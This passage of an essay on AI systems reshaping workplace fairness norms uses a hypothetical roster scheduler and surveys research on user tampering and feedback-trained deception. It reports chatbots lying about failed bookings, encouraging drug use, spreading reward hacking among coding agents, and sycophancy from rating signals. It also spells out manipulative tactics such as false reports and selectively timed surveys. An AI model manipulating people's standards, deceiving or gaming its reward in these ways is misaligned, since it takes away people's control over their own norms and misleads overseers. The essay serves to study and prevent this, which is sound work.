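The mathematics does not show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes until she has started and then welcomes. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would be glad for Diana. Likewise, the scheduler's sums would be the same whether bidding gave the workers evenings they had wanted for years or only saved the managers some overtime pay.

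### From one person to a group

Carroll and colleagues think their model would extend easily to a collective, with each reward function representing the group's combined preferences at a given time. They add that reward functions may not be the best way to represent norms. The roster example supports both remarks, because the arithmetic and the ambiguity in Bob's case also apply to a group, but several other features of his case do not.

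A norm consists of more than people's combined preferences. In the workplace where all 100 workers followed seniority but 85 privately rejected it, adding up their preferences would have given the wrong rule. To represent a norm, θ would also have to include each worker's empirical and normative expectations, which a scheduler could influence as well as her preferences.

To turn 50 isolated users into conspiracy theorists, a system would have to influence each of them directly. In a workplace, a cascade can spread most of the change from person to person, which is why it halved the break-even time.

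After the change, Bob approves of what the system does. But a group that reaches the 50% mark still has 50 members who don't accept the new rule, and all 50 may be among the 80 who accepted the old one. The scheduler earns its 3 points regardless. With a single person, we can at least ask whether his later approval counts for his earlier self. In the group, the approval of workers who have come to like bidding would have to count for colleagues who never did.

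A group's membership can also change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between changing what users are interested in and changing who the users are. A news site that publishes inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away and, as a result, may predict the remaining readers' clicks more accurately. If 40 of the 70 workers who don't accept bidding resigned and nobody replaced them, 30 opponents and 30 supporters would remain. Bidding would then have the acceptance it needed without anyone having changed their mind.

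Having fewer cases to learn from makes a norm harder to influence than an individual's evaluations. A chatbot with a million users can learn from a million cases how people like Bob respond. The procedure that Carroll and colleagues suggest for learning how people's evaluations change depends on such data, and assumes that different people change in similar ways. But a workplace has one roster norm, and a scheduler gets only one attempt at changing it from a given starting point. A company that supplies schedulers to a thousand workplaces would have far more to learn from.

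### Why checking the score reveals nothing

In month 7, an auditor surveys the workers and finds that half of them accept bidding. Nobody has misled her, and she correctly confirms that the scheduler has earned its 3 points.

Reshaping a norm differs from deceiving an evaluator mainly because the acceptance it produces is real, as in the roster example. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained on ratings from simulated users who wanted to book tickets. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, and they rated it highly. Those ratings rested on a false belief, which anyone could have exposed by comparing the chatbot's messages with the tool's error log.

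Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, make a related distinction for systems that recommend news. Such a system might corrupt the function that calculates its reward, for example by changing how the function values certain outcomes. Or it might change the reader so that she clicks more often on what it recommends, which they call *user tampering*. In that case, the clicks are genuine and the reward function counts them correctly.

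They argue that most proposed remedies for reward tampering do not carry over to user tampering. Those remedies are designed to stop the system from corrupting its own picture of the intended standard, on the assumption that its actions can't affect the standard itself. But the recommendations a reader sees help to form her interests, and the scheduler's rosters can alter the workers' standards of fairness.

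A scheduler might still report a false figure during its campaign, and anyone who checked it that day would find the error. But the report might start a cascade that makes the figure true by the next survey. The scheduler may not need to lie at all, since an honest poll can also tip a norm, as it did in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment.

Developers could look for reshaping by asking what the system would have done if it had no influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. To apply this to the scheduler, developers could train a second copy in a simulation where 80 workers always accept seniority and 30 always accept bidding. That copy would gain nothing by using anything but seniority. If the original issued bidding rosters in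 its first month, when they earned nothing, it probably did so because it could change the workers' minds. However, the test depends on the simulated workers used to train the original, and it would miss any kind of influence that they did not respond to.

### Evidence from training experiments

Researchers have shown several times that training can produce influence of this kind, mostly with simulated people. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. They compared ordinary training with *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Both methods rewarded accurate predictions of what users would click. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also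 changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among learners that were more than 60% accurate, it caused more change for the same level of accuracy. They built the possibility of change into the simulation, so their result concerns only how much of that change the training method produces.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is closer to the scheduler's bargain, because the system had to incur a loss first. A recommender chose 30 political articles in sequence for a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Based on research on social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that each right-wing article made her more partisan.

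The recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side the user was on. If she was left-wing, it showed her mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, which she seldom clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which she now clicked more often than she would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not use this tactic on centrists, on whom it had no effect. Repeated training runs kept arriving at this polarizing policy, even though a crude policy that did not deliberately polarize anyone got about as many clicks. In this simulation, training could therefore produce influence without a large advantage in clicks.

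Williams and colleagues extended the evidence to language models. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be safe, and rewarded it for positive ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and violence among users who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users would reward such answers, the model learned to recognize those users from hints about their character and behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change.

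Much of what the models learned was deception or flattery, but one task resembled reshaping. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation had them enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead. Their higher ratings were sincere, though Williams and colleagues describe this set-up as unrealistic.

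Filtering the training data reduced the harm in some tasks but not all. When a filter removed conversations that another model judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but tried to talk users out of travelling instead. Similarly, if a filter caught false reports about the workforce, a scheduler might still rely on selective but accurate ones.

These experiments rewarded influence on individual users, or on a pool of users who had no expectations of one another. None of the simulated people followed a rule because others did.

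El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized language models to win over simulated buyers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The figures measure how the models' messages changed and how well audiences received them, but they don't show that audiences adopted new standards.

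*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that Meta trained partly to attract "Love Reactions", the heart symbols that users can attach to a reply. The researchers randomly assigned real users to one of three versions, each handling at least a million prompts. Compared with a version that gave hearts no weight, one that gave them a small weight received 9.7% more hearts, and one that gave them a larger weight received 28% more. The chatbot's tone became more positive and "bubbly". When the researchers pushed the training too far, it began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The experiment shows that training on live feedback can produce behavior that makes people respond, but not that the users' own standards changed, for instance that they began to find a plain goodbye rude.

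Studies from 2026 deal with groups, but they don't reward a system for influencing one. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make people's preferences more predictable. In their model of a population, people use an assistant more when its picture of their values is accurate. This can produce a "trust trap", in which a user's values and her assistant's picture of them stay close together, and usage stays high, while both move away from the values of the society around them. A company that judged its assistant by usage wouldn't detect this. But the modellers set the strength of the assistant's influence, so the simulation can't show whether an assistant would learn to use that influence.

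*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* studies what real people adopt from one another. Participants resisted expressions that seemed to come from an AI system, but were drawn to ones close to the group's norm. As the share of AI agents rose, the similarity of the agents' descriptions increased this pressure to conform. This effect could arise from the agents' similarity alone, even if training never rewarded them for influencing the group.

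*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a group norm in a fuller sense, though the group consisted of AI coding agents. The agents seldom cheated on software tests when they worked alone, and their instructions forbade it. But after an automated check accepted one agent's cheat, cheating spread through the team. The agents took the accepted violation as a sign of what the group tolerated. Claude Opus 5.5 was least inclined to cheat. All the agents were released models with fixed weights, so none of them learned during the experiment that they could gain by changing the group's norm.

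There is separate evidence that training can teach a system to influence individuals for reward and that AI systems can shift what a group adopts or tolerates. An experiment could test the two together by training a scheduler on several groups whose members follow a rule because the others do. It would reward the scheduler more under a different rule and check whether the scheduler learned to accept lower reward at first to get the groups to switch.

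### Selection without a plan

A sceptic may reply that today's AI systems don't run campaigns whose benefits take six months to appear. A capable model could easily do the scheduler's calculations if asked, but developers commonly train chatbots on ratings of a single reply or conversation, so training doesn't reward effects that appear months later. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not produce much more harm than horizons of one or two.

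Short horizons rule out some kinds of influence, but Carroll and colleagues show that they leave others in place and can even encourage them. Clickbait raises a reader's engagement now and lowers her trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will recommend it, and one with a longer horizon may not. A scheduler that its developers scored only on each month's ratings might print "most of your colleagues find this roster fair" above the rating form. If this raised the month's ratings, training would reinforce it. The sentence would also change what workers believed about their colleagues, and after some months it might change the norm, although training had never rewarded the scheduler for changing the norm.

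Slow influence can also arise without foresight, through selection. Krueger and colleagues showed this in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always scores half a point more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's score by a full point. The researchers set each learner to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should have defected. Ordinary learners almost always did. When the researchers added population-based training with a large population, the learners often cooperated, because the procedure copied those that were scoring well after happening to cooperate earlier.

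Suppose a supplier runs slightly different versions of the scheduler in 20 similar workplaces, and one of them happens to favour bidding. After a year this version has scored 24 points and the others 12 each, so the supplier installs copies of it elsewhere. No version planned this, and the supplier may know only that this one scores well. If the supplier compared totals every three months, the version would have 0 points against the others' 3 at the first comparison, and the supplier would withdraw it before its score rose. But if the supplier looked only at the latest month's score, as Krueger and colleagues' procedure did at the end of each interval, the version would lead from the fifth month, because its early low scores would no longer count.

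Even a single learner that doesn't look ahead can end up sacrificing immediate reward. In Krueger and colleagues' game, a simple learner that gave no weight to the future and faced no selection still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its cooperative moves usually followed other cooperative moves, so it associated cooperating with the good payoffs that the previous move had earned. A scheduler that had drifted into using bidding might likewise keep using it because recent months of bidding had scored well, even though its own earlier rosters had made bidding acceptable.

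Companies already select models by how users respond. Han and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how likely a reply was to receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from real users. The researchers propose using this score, together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to decide which versions to release. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. None of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, but a company that released only the highest-scoring versions would still move its chatbot towards whatever attracted hearts.

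OpenAI's April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model shows how this can go wrong without any person or AI having to plan it. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The small number of users who tried the new model in comparison tests seemed to like it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought it seemed slightly "off", but the company released the more flattering model because users had rated it positively.

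Users then complained and OpenAI withdrew the update, so selection can also correct itself. This correction would be weaker against a slow change in a norm. Most complaints would come in the first months, while bidding was still unpopular, and a supplier that waited for them to stop would later receive sincere approval.

Whether selection favours changing the norm also depends on whether the company compares individuals or whole groups. Meta assigned individual users to different versions of its chatbot. If a supplier did this within one workplace, showing messages in favour of bidding to only half the workers, any change in the norm would affect both halves. The messages would seem to make little difference, and the supplier would have no reason to keep them. If it compared whole workplaces, it would see the full benefit.

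Krueger and colleagues used a similar idea to remove the incentive. Their method, *context swapping*, rotates learners among copies of the environment, so that when one learner gives up reward, another gets the benefit. A supplier could do the same by moving versions of the scheduler between workplaces every month. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, context swapping brought cooperation back to nearly the level seen under ordinary training in most conditions, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

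## What is wrong with a norm that an AI system brought about

Suppose a year has passed and all 100 workers now follow bidding. They expect it of one another, and 80 of them think it fair. Bidding is now their norm, so the scheduler is following the managers' instruction to be fair by the workers' own standards. It also scores three times as many points as it did under seniority. It isn't obvious who, if anyone, has a complaint, or what the complaint would be.

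The answer may depend on how the workers came to accept bidding. It could have happened in any of these ways:

- The scheduler published an accurate survey, which showed the workers that most of them had privately turned against seniority.
- The scheduler falsely reported that at least 15 workers backed bidding, and the cascade that followed made the report true.
- The rosters drifted. Each month's roster looked a little more like the result of bidding, nobody announced anything, and eventually seniority seemed old-fashioned.
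- The managers paid a bonus of $50 a month to anyone who placed bids. They stopped paying once everyone was bidding and expected the others to.

The main answers come from arguments about property, justice and power that are mostly older than AI.

### If fairness is a convention

Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, argues that people have rules of property because goods are scarce and generosity is limited. If goods were plentiful or people were generous to everyone, nobody would need the rules or would have thought of them. People arrive at them through "a general sense of common interest" that they express to one another, and ideas of justice and injustice come only afterwards. On this view, the long-serving workers can't call bidding unjust by appealing to a standard of justice that existed before any convention.

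Hume could still criticize a rule for doing harm. He thought people approve of justice out of sympathy with the public interest. But because a single just act can be harmful, he thought they should judge the usefulness of the whole system of rules. Returning a fortune to a miser may do no good, but everyone gains from secure property. Similarly, losing one Friday evening is no objection to bidding if everyone is better off with the rule than with a quarrel over every roster. But seniority also passes this test, so the test doesn't help to choose between the two rules.

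Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, gives a version based on game theory. He thinks fairness evolved as a way of choosing among equilibria. If history had gone differently, people would share things in some other way, and their norms would seem just as well founded to them.

We can still say that a norm is bad for people. In the Stag Hunt, two players get 4 each in one equilibrium and 2 each in the other, so both would gain by moving from the second to the first. But the choice between seniority and bidding is more like another of Binmore's games, in which one equilibrium gives 2 to Adam and 1 to Eve, and the other gives 1 to Adam and 2 to Eve. To say which is fairer, people have to weigh Adam's gain against Eve's. Binmore thinks they pick up the weights from their culture, and that the weights reflect who has power in it. If the scheduler changed the weights, the workers would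 have no neutral way to check the result.

Binmore does hold that one part of fairness is universal. He argues that all the fairness norms people successfully use in daily life have the structure of John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it. In a published reply, the economist Robert Sugden doubts that everyday norms need anything so elaborate. At a crossroads, the driver who arrives first usually goes first. Sugden thinks pushing in is unfair because people generally follow this rule and a breach harms the other driver. After a year of bidding, the workers would probably also think it unfair if a colleague claimed Friday off because of her long service.

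Conventionalists can account for deliberate changes to a norm. *Review of "Natural Justice" by Ken Binmore* (2024) discusses Binmore's example of Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. On his account, driving on the right was immoral before the switch and moral after it, and anyone who campaigned for the switch was only saying that she wanted driving on the right to become moral. Hédoin argues in *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism* that the conventionalist defence of Binmore's theory has a drawback, because it implies that there is nothing special about morality or fairness norms.

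A conventionalist can still criticize how the norm changed. The drifting rosters broke the seniority rule while it was in force, and the false report broke whatever norm of honesty the workers had. But these violations in March don't make bidding unfair in December. A system that could change the roster norm might also be able to change the norm people would have used to condemn its methods.

### If acceptance can be mistaken

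Other philosophers think a whole group can accept an unfair rule, which is a different mistake from being wrong about which rule the group has. Scanlon says in *Contractualism and utilitarianism* that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". "Informed" excludes agreement that depends on false beliefs about consequences, even if those beliefs are reasonable. "Unforced" excludes coercion and deals that people accept because they can't hold out for better terms.

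Scanlon asks what people could reasonably *reject*, rather than accept, because unusually self-sacrificing people might reasonably agree to severe hardships that an alternative rule would have spared everyone. They could also reasonably refuse, and that is enough to put the rule in doubt. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon, 2025), he regrets calling his theory "contractualism", since the name suggests that morality rests on an agreement, whereas he bases it on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles.

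Suppose one worker has to be at home every evening to look after her father. Under bidding she uses up her points by the tenth of the month and works late for the rest of it. She might accept this because her colleagues do and she doesn't want to make a fuss. She could still reasonably reject the rule if exempting carers would mean only an occasional extra late evening for each of the others. If so, bidding without an exemption is unfair to her even if all 100 workers approve of it, no matter how they came to approve of it.

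But the new rule may not be unfair. Scanlon expects many sets of rules to pass his test. He says that where people need some rule of a given kind, convention has to settle which one, and breaking the established rule is then wrong. If seniority and bidding are both acceptable, his view therefore has the same practical result as Sugden's. A worker who resents how bidding came about would still wrong her colleagues by ignoring it.

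The change itself may be unfair even if both the old and new rules are acceptable. Someone with 15 years' service probably took the worst shifts when she was new and expected to have first choice later. If bidding replaces seniority just as her turn comes, she could reasonably reject the switch unless it gave her something for those years, such as extra points for a while. A new workplace, though, could adopt bidding from the start without wronging anybody.

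Critics may reply that the word "reasonably" hides a lot of judgment. Scanlon accepts that some questions about reasons may have no definite answer, and that his theory seems to demand more of people than many of them think morality does. He contrasts it with Gerald Gaus's theory, which requires each person to have sufficient reason, by her own standards, to prefer a rule to having none. Almost all the workers would prefer either rule to monthly arguments, so both rules come close to passing this easier test. Scanlon objects that Gaus's test lets one person block a rule that would help others if she thinks they are undeserving.

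### If the way people came to accept it matters

In *Sour grapes*, Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice if their wants have adjusted to what they can get. He calls such wants *adaptive preferences*. They arise without any decision, as a way of escaping the frustration of wanting what one can't have. In the fable that the title refers to, a fox who can't reach some grapes comes to believe they are sour.

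He distinguishes this from manipulation, in which other people deliberately shape someone's wants, and from learning. A farm worker who moves to the city may come to prefer the city because she now knows both ways of life, or because she has resigned herself to it. Moving her back would help show which, since a preference that comes from resignation tends to reverse and one that comes from learning usually doesn't.

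Elster also tentatively proposes a condition for a preference to be a person's own. When her options change, she may become indifferent between two things she used to rank, but she should not reverse their ranking. A fox who has given up on grapes, for example, has no reason to switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. A worker who preferred seniority to bidding and now thinks the two rules equally good would meet the condition, but she would fail it if she now preferred bidding. Taken alone, the condition is too strict, because a worker who came to prefer bidding after trying it and liking it would also fail.

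Norms also make the experiment of going back harder to interpret. If the managers restored seniority for three months, a worker might follow it again just because her colleagues did. To detect resignation, one would have to ask her which rule she thinks is *fairer* (her personal normative belief) and see whether that had changed back too.

Elster argues that freeing people from adaptive preferences can be an improvement even if it doesn't make them happier. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the Industrial Revolution raised people's wants faster than their ability to satisfy them, and left them more frustrated. Even then, he argues, it could have been an improvement, because their wants were more autonomous. If he is right, a fall in complaints about the roster is weak evidence that the scheduler has served the workers well, because they may have stopped hoping for anything else.

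### If the complaint is about power

A worker might like bidding, find no sign that anybody tricked her, and still object that the scheduler was able to bring the norm about. Elster quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who suggested that getting others to have the desires you want them to have is "the supreme exercise of power".

Drawing on Paul Veyne's work on the ancient world, Elster argues that rulers can induce convenient beliefs in their subjects only as a by-product of doing something else. He adds that subjects resign themselves because frustration is hard to bear, not because their resignation benefits the rulers. The experiments on persuasion and tipping count against his first claim, since the researchers set out to change what people believed or did and often succeeded. His second claim is less secure for an AI system. If a supplier keeps whichever version of its scheduler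 wins the most approval, workers come to approve partly because their approval benefits the supplier.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of *domination* explains the worker's objection whether or not the influence was deliberate. In his theory, one party dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices and the other can't control how it uses that power. A kind master's slave is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could. Similarly, the workers are in a weak position if the scheduler can change the standard they judge it by, even if it never does. The power may really belong to the managers who set the scheduler's targets, or to the supplier who trains it.

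This view needs some limits when applied to norms. A popular worker may change what her colleagues think is fair by complaining in the canteen, and they have no formal control over her either. But they can answer back, and she has to work under whatever norm results.

### The same norm by four routes

| How bidding became the norm | If fairness is a convention | If acceptance can be mistaken | If the process matters | If power matters |
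|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate survey | No complaint | Only if bidding is unfair | No complaint | Depends on who controls what the scheduler publishes |
| False report | About the lie only | About the lie, and about bidding if it is unfair | Manipulation, if deliberate | Yes |
| Drifting rosters | About breaking seniority while it was in force | About the switch, and about bidding if it is unfair | Adaptive preferences, if workers had no alternative | Yes |
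| Bonus | No complaint | If some workers couldn't afford to refuse it, or if bidding is unfair | Depends on why approval followed | Unless workers had a say in it |

The accurate survey seems the most innocent method, but whoever runs it can still influence the norm by choosing the question and the month. YES! Magazine's *The Social Science Behind How Change Happens* (2019) describes the men in the Saudi study as "in a sense leashed" by a norm that most of them privately rejected. Telling such people the truth lets them do what they already wanted. But Andreoni and colleagues' poll showed that even a survey that tells people little new can tip a norm. If a scheduler published accurate surveys only when they favoured bidding, it would never deceive anyone about a figure, but the workers would still lack control over a powerful influence on their own norm.

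The false report is hard to judge because the belief it created soon becomes true. By December the workers correctly believe that everyone follows bidding, so their present acceptance could count as informed. But the report was still a lie, and Cohen (2015), in *The original position and Scanlon's contractualism*, explains that lying is wrong on Scanlon's theory because people could reasonably reject principles that permit it. The lie may have deceived few people, however, since only five workers had to believe the report for the cascade to start, and a long-serving worker who never read it may have lost the most from it.

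Drifting rosters involve no false statement and need no argument, but they fit Elster's description of how adaptive preferences arise, since workers can't choose a different roster. He suggests that if someone wants to do something and knows she is free not to, the want doesn't come from necessity. Letting workers opt back into seniority would give some assurance that their preferences aren't adaptive, although one worker can't return to a norm that depends on everyone else following it.

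The bonus is offered openly, and workers can refuse it. But a worker who is behind on the rent may not feel able to, and Scanlon's term "unforced" is meant to exclude agreement that depends on a weak bargaining position. Also, if 60 workers take the money and abandon seniority, the 40 who refuse lose the rule too, without being paid for it.

Taking money doesn't show approval either. Studies cited in *Social Norms and Social Roles* (Sunstein, 1996) found that people usually ask for about twice as much to accept losing something as they would pay to keep it, and that the gap is far larger for some environmental goods. Sunstein attributes part of the gap to shame, because someone who accepts money to let trees die feels responsible for their death. Workers might likewise feel that they had sold out their older colleagues, and might place bids for months before they thought bidding was fair.

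### Reformers change norms too

The best defence of the scheduler is that people have always changed norms on purpose, often for the better. Sunstein calls those who try *norm entrepreneurs*. Many people follow norms they privately dislike, and a norm entrepreneur can use this by showing her own commitment, building a coalition and making the norm easier to defy. He thinks something like this helped end apartheid in South Africa and communism in Eastern Europe. Both fell faster than anyone expected, partly because fear had hidden how many people opposed them.

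Sunstein also argues that governments can't avoid affecting norms and sometimes ought to change them, because individuals can't do it alone. Hockey players may all want the protection of a helmet but go without if wearing one looks cowardly. When a rule requires helmets, wearing one no longer suggests cowardice. He concedes that such changes can leave some people worse off, and that government action is harder to justify when only a bare majority wants the change. The tools he lists range from statements of fact to persuasion, taxes, subsidies and coercion. That list would cover the accurate survey and the bonus but not the false report.

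Even well-meant efforts to change a norm can involve some staging. In an experiment that Sunstein describes, the psychologist Robert Cialdini put flyers on parked cars. Over a third of drivers threw theirs on the ground, but almost none did so if they had just seen a passer-by, who was working for Cialdini, pick up litter. Few people would object to cleaner streets, but the drivers mistook a performance for an ordinary person's behaviour.

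Conventionalists can mostly accept the defence. Binmore admits that he has no moral authority for the reforms he wants, and thinks nobody else has any either. If enough people with similar hopes are close to power, he writes, they can shift the social contract just because they want to. That applies to the managers as much as to any reformer, but also to the workers if they want seniority back.

For Scanlon, the fact that reformers change norms on purpose doesn't determine whether the change is justified. People subject to apartheid could reasonably reject its rules, so there was good reason to replace them. The scheduler's defenders would need to make the same kind of case for bidding, and saving the managers overtime would not be enough if the burden fell on the worker with the sick father.

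Those who care about the process can distinguish reforms that release opinions people already hold from reforms that produce new ones. *Growing Outrage* (Sunstein, 2018) makes a similar distinction about outrage. When norms weaken, people may express outrage they had been suppressing, or they may come to feel outrage they did not feel before. The survey released opinions that workers already held, while the drifting rosters produced new ones. Producing new opinions needs more justification, but it can't always be wrong, since education does it too.

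The defence does least to answer the objection about power. Sunstein himself says that objections to government persuasion are hard to sustain "at least if government is subject to democratic controls". He also thinks it matters who is speaking. Smoking among African-American teenagers fell to about a quarter of its earlier level in a decade, while the rate among white teenagers hardly changed. He gives some of the credit to a campaign from within the African-American community, with posters that showed a skeleton resembling the Marlboro man lighting a cigarette for a black child. He writes that the same posters would have meant something quite different if state officials had issued them.

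Campaigners like these live with the norms they promote, and they can lose the argument. The scheduler doesn't work late shifts, the workers may not be able to see its campaign, and it gets a higher score if the norm changes. The same objection applies to governments, which sometimes gain from a change in norms, such as when people come to expect less privacy, but voters can at least remove a government. A yearly vote on whether to keep the scheduler would give the workers real control only if they could judge it by something other than its own reports and the standards it had taught them.

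## Ways to define the target so that changing the norm earns nothing

An *anchored target* ties the scheduler's score to what the workers accepted at a fixed time before the scheduler arrived, or to what they would have accepted without its influence. The scheduler can't have taught them either standard. Developers could also shorten the period over which the scheduler plans, keep its predictions from the workers, or recognize a change of norm only if it came through an agreed procedure.

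The earlier example of a scheduler that gains by promoting bidding can serve as a test. Using seniority earns it 1 point a month. Using bidding earns it 3, but it must first promote bidding for four months, earning nothing, to raise the number of workers who accept it from 30 to 50. Over a year, complying with the norm earns 12 points and reshaping it earns 24.

### Acceptance at a fixed date

Suppose the managers survey the workers on 1 January and reward only rosters that follow a rule at least half of them accepted that day. Bidding then earns nothing, however many workers come to accept it later. Over a year, promoting bidding earns 0 points, while using seniority earns 12.

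Philosophers have a similar device. A concept is *response-dependent* if whether it applies to something depends on how people respond to it. Being funny is a plausible example, since it is hard to see how a joke that could never amuse anyone would be funny. If fairness is response-dependent too, a drug that made all 100 workers approve of bidding would make bidding fair. Someone who finds that hard to accept can *rigidify* the concept by tying it to the responses people actually have now. "Fair" then means roughly "what we, as we actually are now, accept". The drugged workers would approve of bidding, but it would still be unfair by our present standard. The words "actually" and "now" exclude the responses we would have in other circumstances or at other times.

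However, any group can use this device. After a year of bidding, the workers could also speak of "what we actually now accept", and they would mean bidding. Rigidifying keeps a standard constant from one point of view, but it gives no reason to prefer the workers' point of view in January to the one they hold in December.

The same difficulty arises whenever developers update the anchor. If the managers repeat the survey every January, the scheduler can comply for eight months and promote bidding for the last four. It then earns 44 points over two years (8 in the first and 36 in the second), compared with 24 for complying throughout. Carroll and colleagues make a related point about retraining. Once a system has locked someone into a preference, she may express that same preference when developers next ask.

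If the managers never update the anchor, it preserves whatever the workers happened to accept at the time, including any mistakes. It also doesn't cover questions that nobody asked in January, such as how to share Sunday shifts if the workplace starts opening on Sundays. And it may give the scheduler a new reason to influence people. Suppose the workers turn against seniority after discussing it among themselves. They start calling in sick, the late shifts no longer run smoothly, and the scheduler loses points. It can't recover them by switching to bidding, so it would gain by campaigning for the old norm.

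An anchor can even turn people against the standard it came from. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that judges everything by his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it. Similarly, workers might approve of strictly enforced seniority in January and loathe it six months later, but the scheduler would still score highly for enforcing it.

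### The cost of anchoring

In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, personal assistants pull people back towards their past values. The complete rule changes a user's values V in each step by

α × (M − V) + s × (N − V) + w × (E − V) + a small random amount

The first term is the assistant's pull towards M, its picture of her values. N is the average of her neighbours' values, E is the values that would serve her best in current conditions, and s and w are the weights she gives to neighbours and to experience. Tomašev and colleagues call α *alignment strength* because it represents how closely the assistant's conversation follows its picture of her. The assistant also updates M at each step, by λ × (V − M).

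Suppose conditions change steadily, so that E moves by v in every step. Leaving out neighbours and chance, the user's values end up trailing E by

v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

At the model's default settings (α and λ of 0.1, w of 0.05), she is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull she would be 20 steps behind, and with an α of 0.4 she would be 100 behind. She may not notice, because the gap between her values and the assistant's estimate of them is v/λ whatever α is, so the assistant seems equally accurate in all these cases.

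Sudden changes are also harder to recover from. In simulations, recovery took longer as α rose, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In one run with α at 0.5, people remained badly adapted after a large shock and kept using their assistants heavily.

A fixed-date anchor corresponds to a λ of zero, because M never changes. Suppose a worker's approval of seniority is 70 when the managers set the anchor. Later the workplace hires many parents of small children, and an approval of 40 would suit the new conditions better. With an α of 0.1 and a w of 0.05, the anchor pulls her approval twice as hard as experience, so it settles at 60. If the assistant kept updating its picture of her, her approval would eventually reach 40.

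With norms, the values that serve a person best depend partly on what everybody else values. Tomašev and colleagues represent this by letting E also move towards the population's average values, at a rate κ. The speed at which both people and conditions change is then

v / (1 + (κ/w) × (1 + α/λ))

If κ equals w, change proceeds at half its original speed when assistants exert no pull, at a third with the default settings, and at a sixth when α is 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". People who change slowly also slow change in the conditions around them, which then give them less reason to change.

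The model practically assumes that a pull towards the past slows people down. Its contribution is to show how the delays compound. It also assumes that E is the right direction to move in. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions may favour something harmful, such as weaker protection of human rights, in which case a strong anchor might protect people.

One proposal is to weaken the pull and update the anchor M faster whenever a worker falls behind. But the scheduler can only tell that a worker has fallen behind if it knows where people should be heading. Fast updates also soon absorb any change that the scheduler itself has caused, while slow updates hold back the workers' own changes of mind.

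### What people would have accepted without the system

Developers could avoid this choice if they could separate the two kinds of change. Suppose staff turnover alone would raise acceptance of bidding by one point a month. Without the scheduler, acceptance would reach 34 after four months and 50 after 20. If the score used these figures, a campaign that brought actual acceptance to 50 in four months would earn nothing. After 20 months, bidding would earn 3 points a month, whether or not the scheduler had promoted it.

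Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to train systems on this principle. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. The workers' sense of fairness is a good candidate. Developers draw a diagram of how the system's actions affect its score. A roster affects the scheduler's score directly, by getting the shifts covered, and indirectly, by changing what the workers accept. A *path-specific objective* counts only the direct effect. To calculate it, developers score each roster as if what the workers accept had developed as it would have under some default behaviour. A system that maximizes this score has no incentive to control the delicate part.

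In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. When the researchers made one action in ten random, the agent sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short way. A scheduler trained like this would not campaign for bidding. But if a software fault produced bidding rosters for four months and the workers got used to them, the scheduler would keep using bidding.

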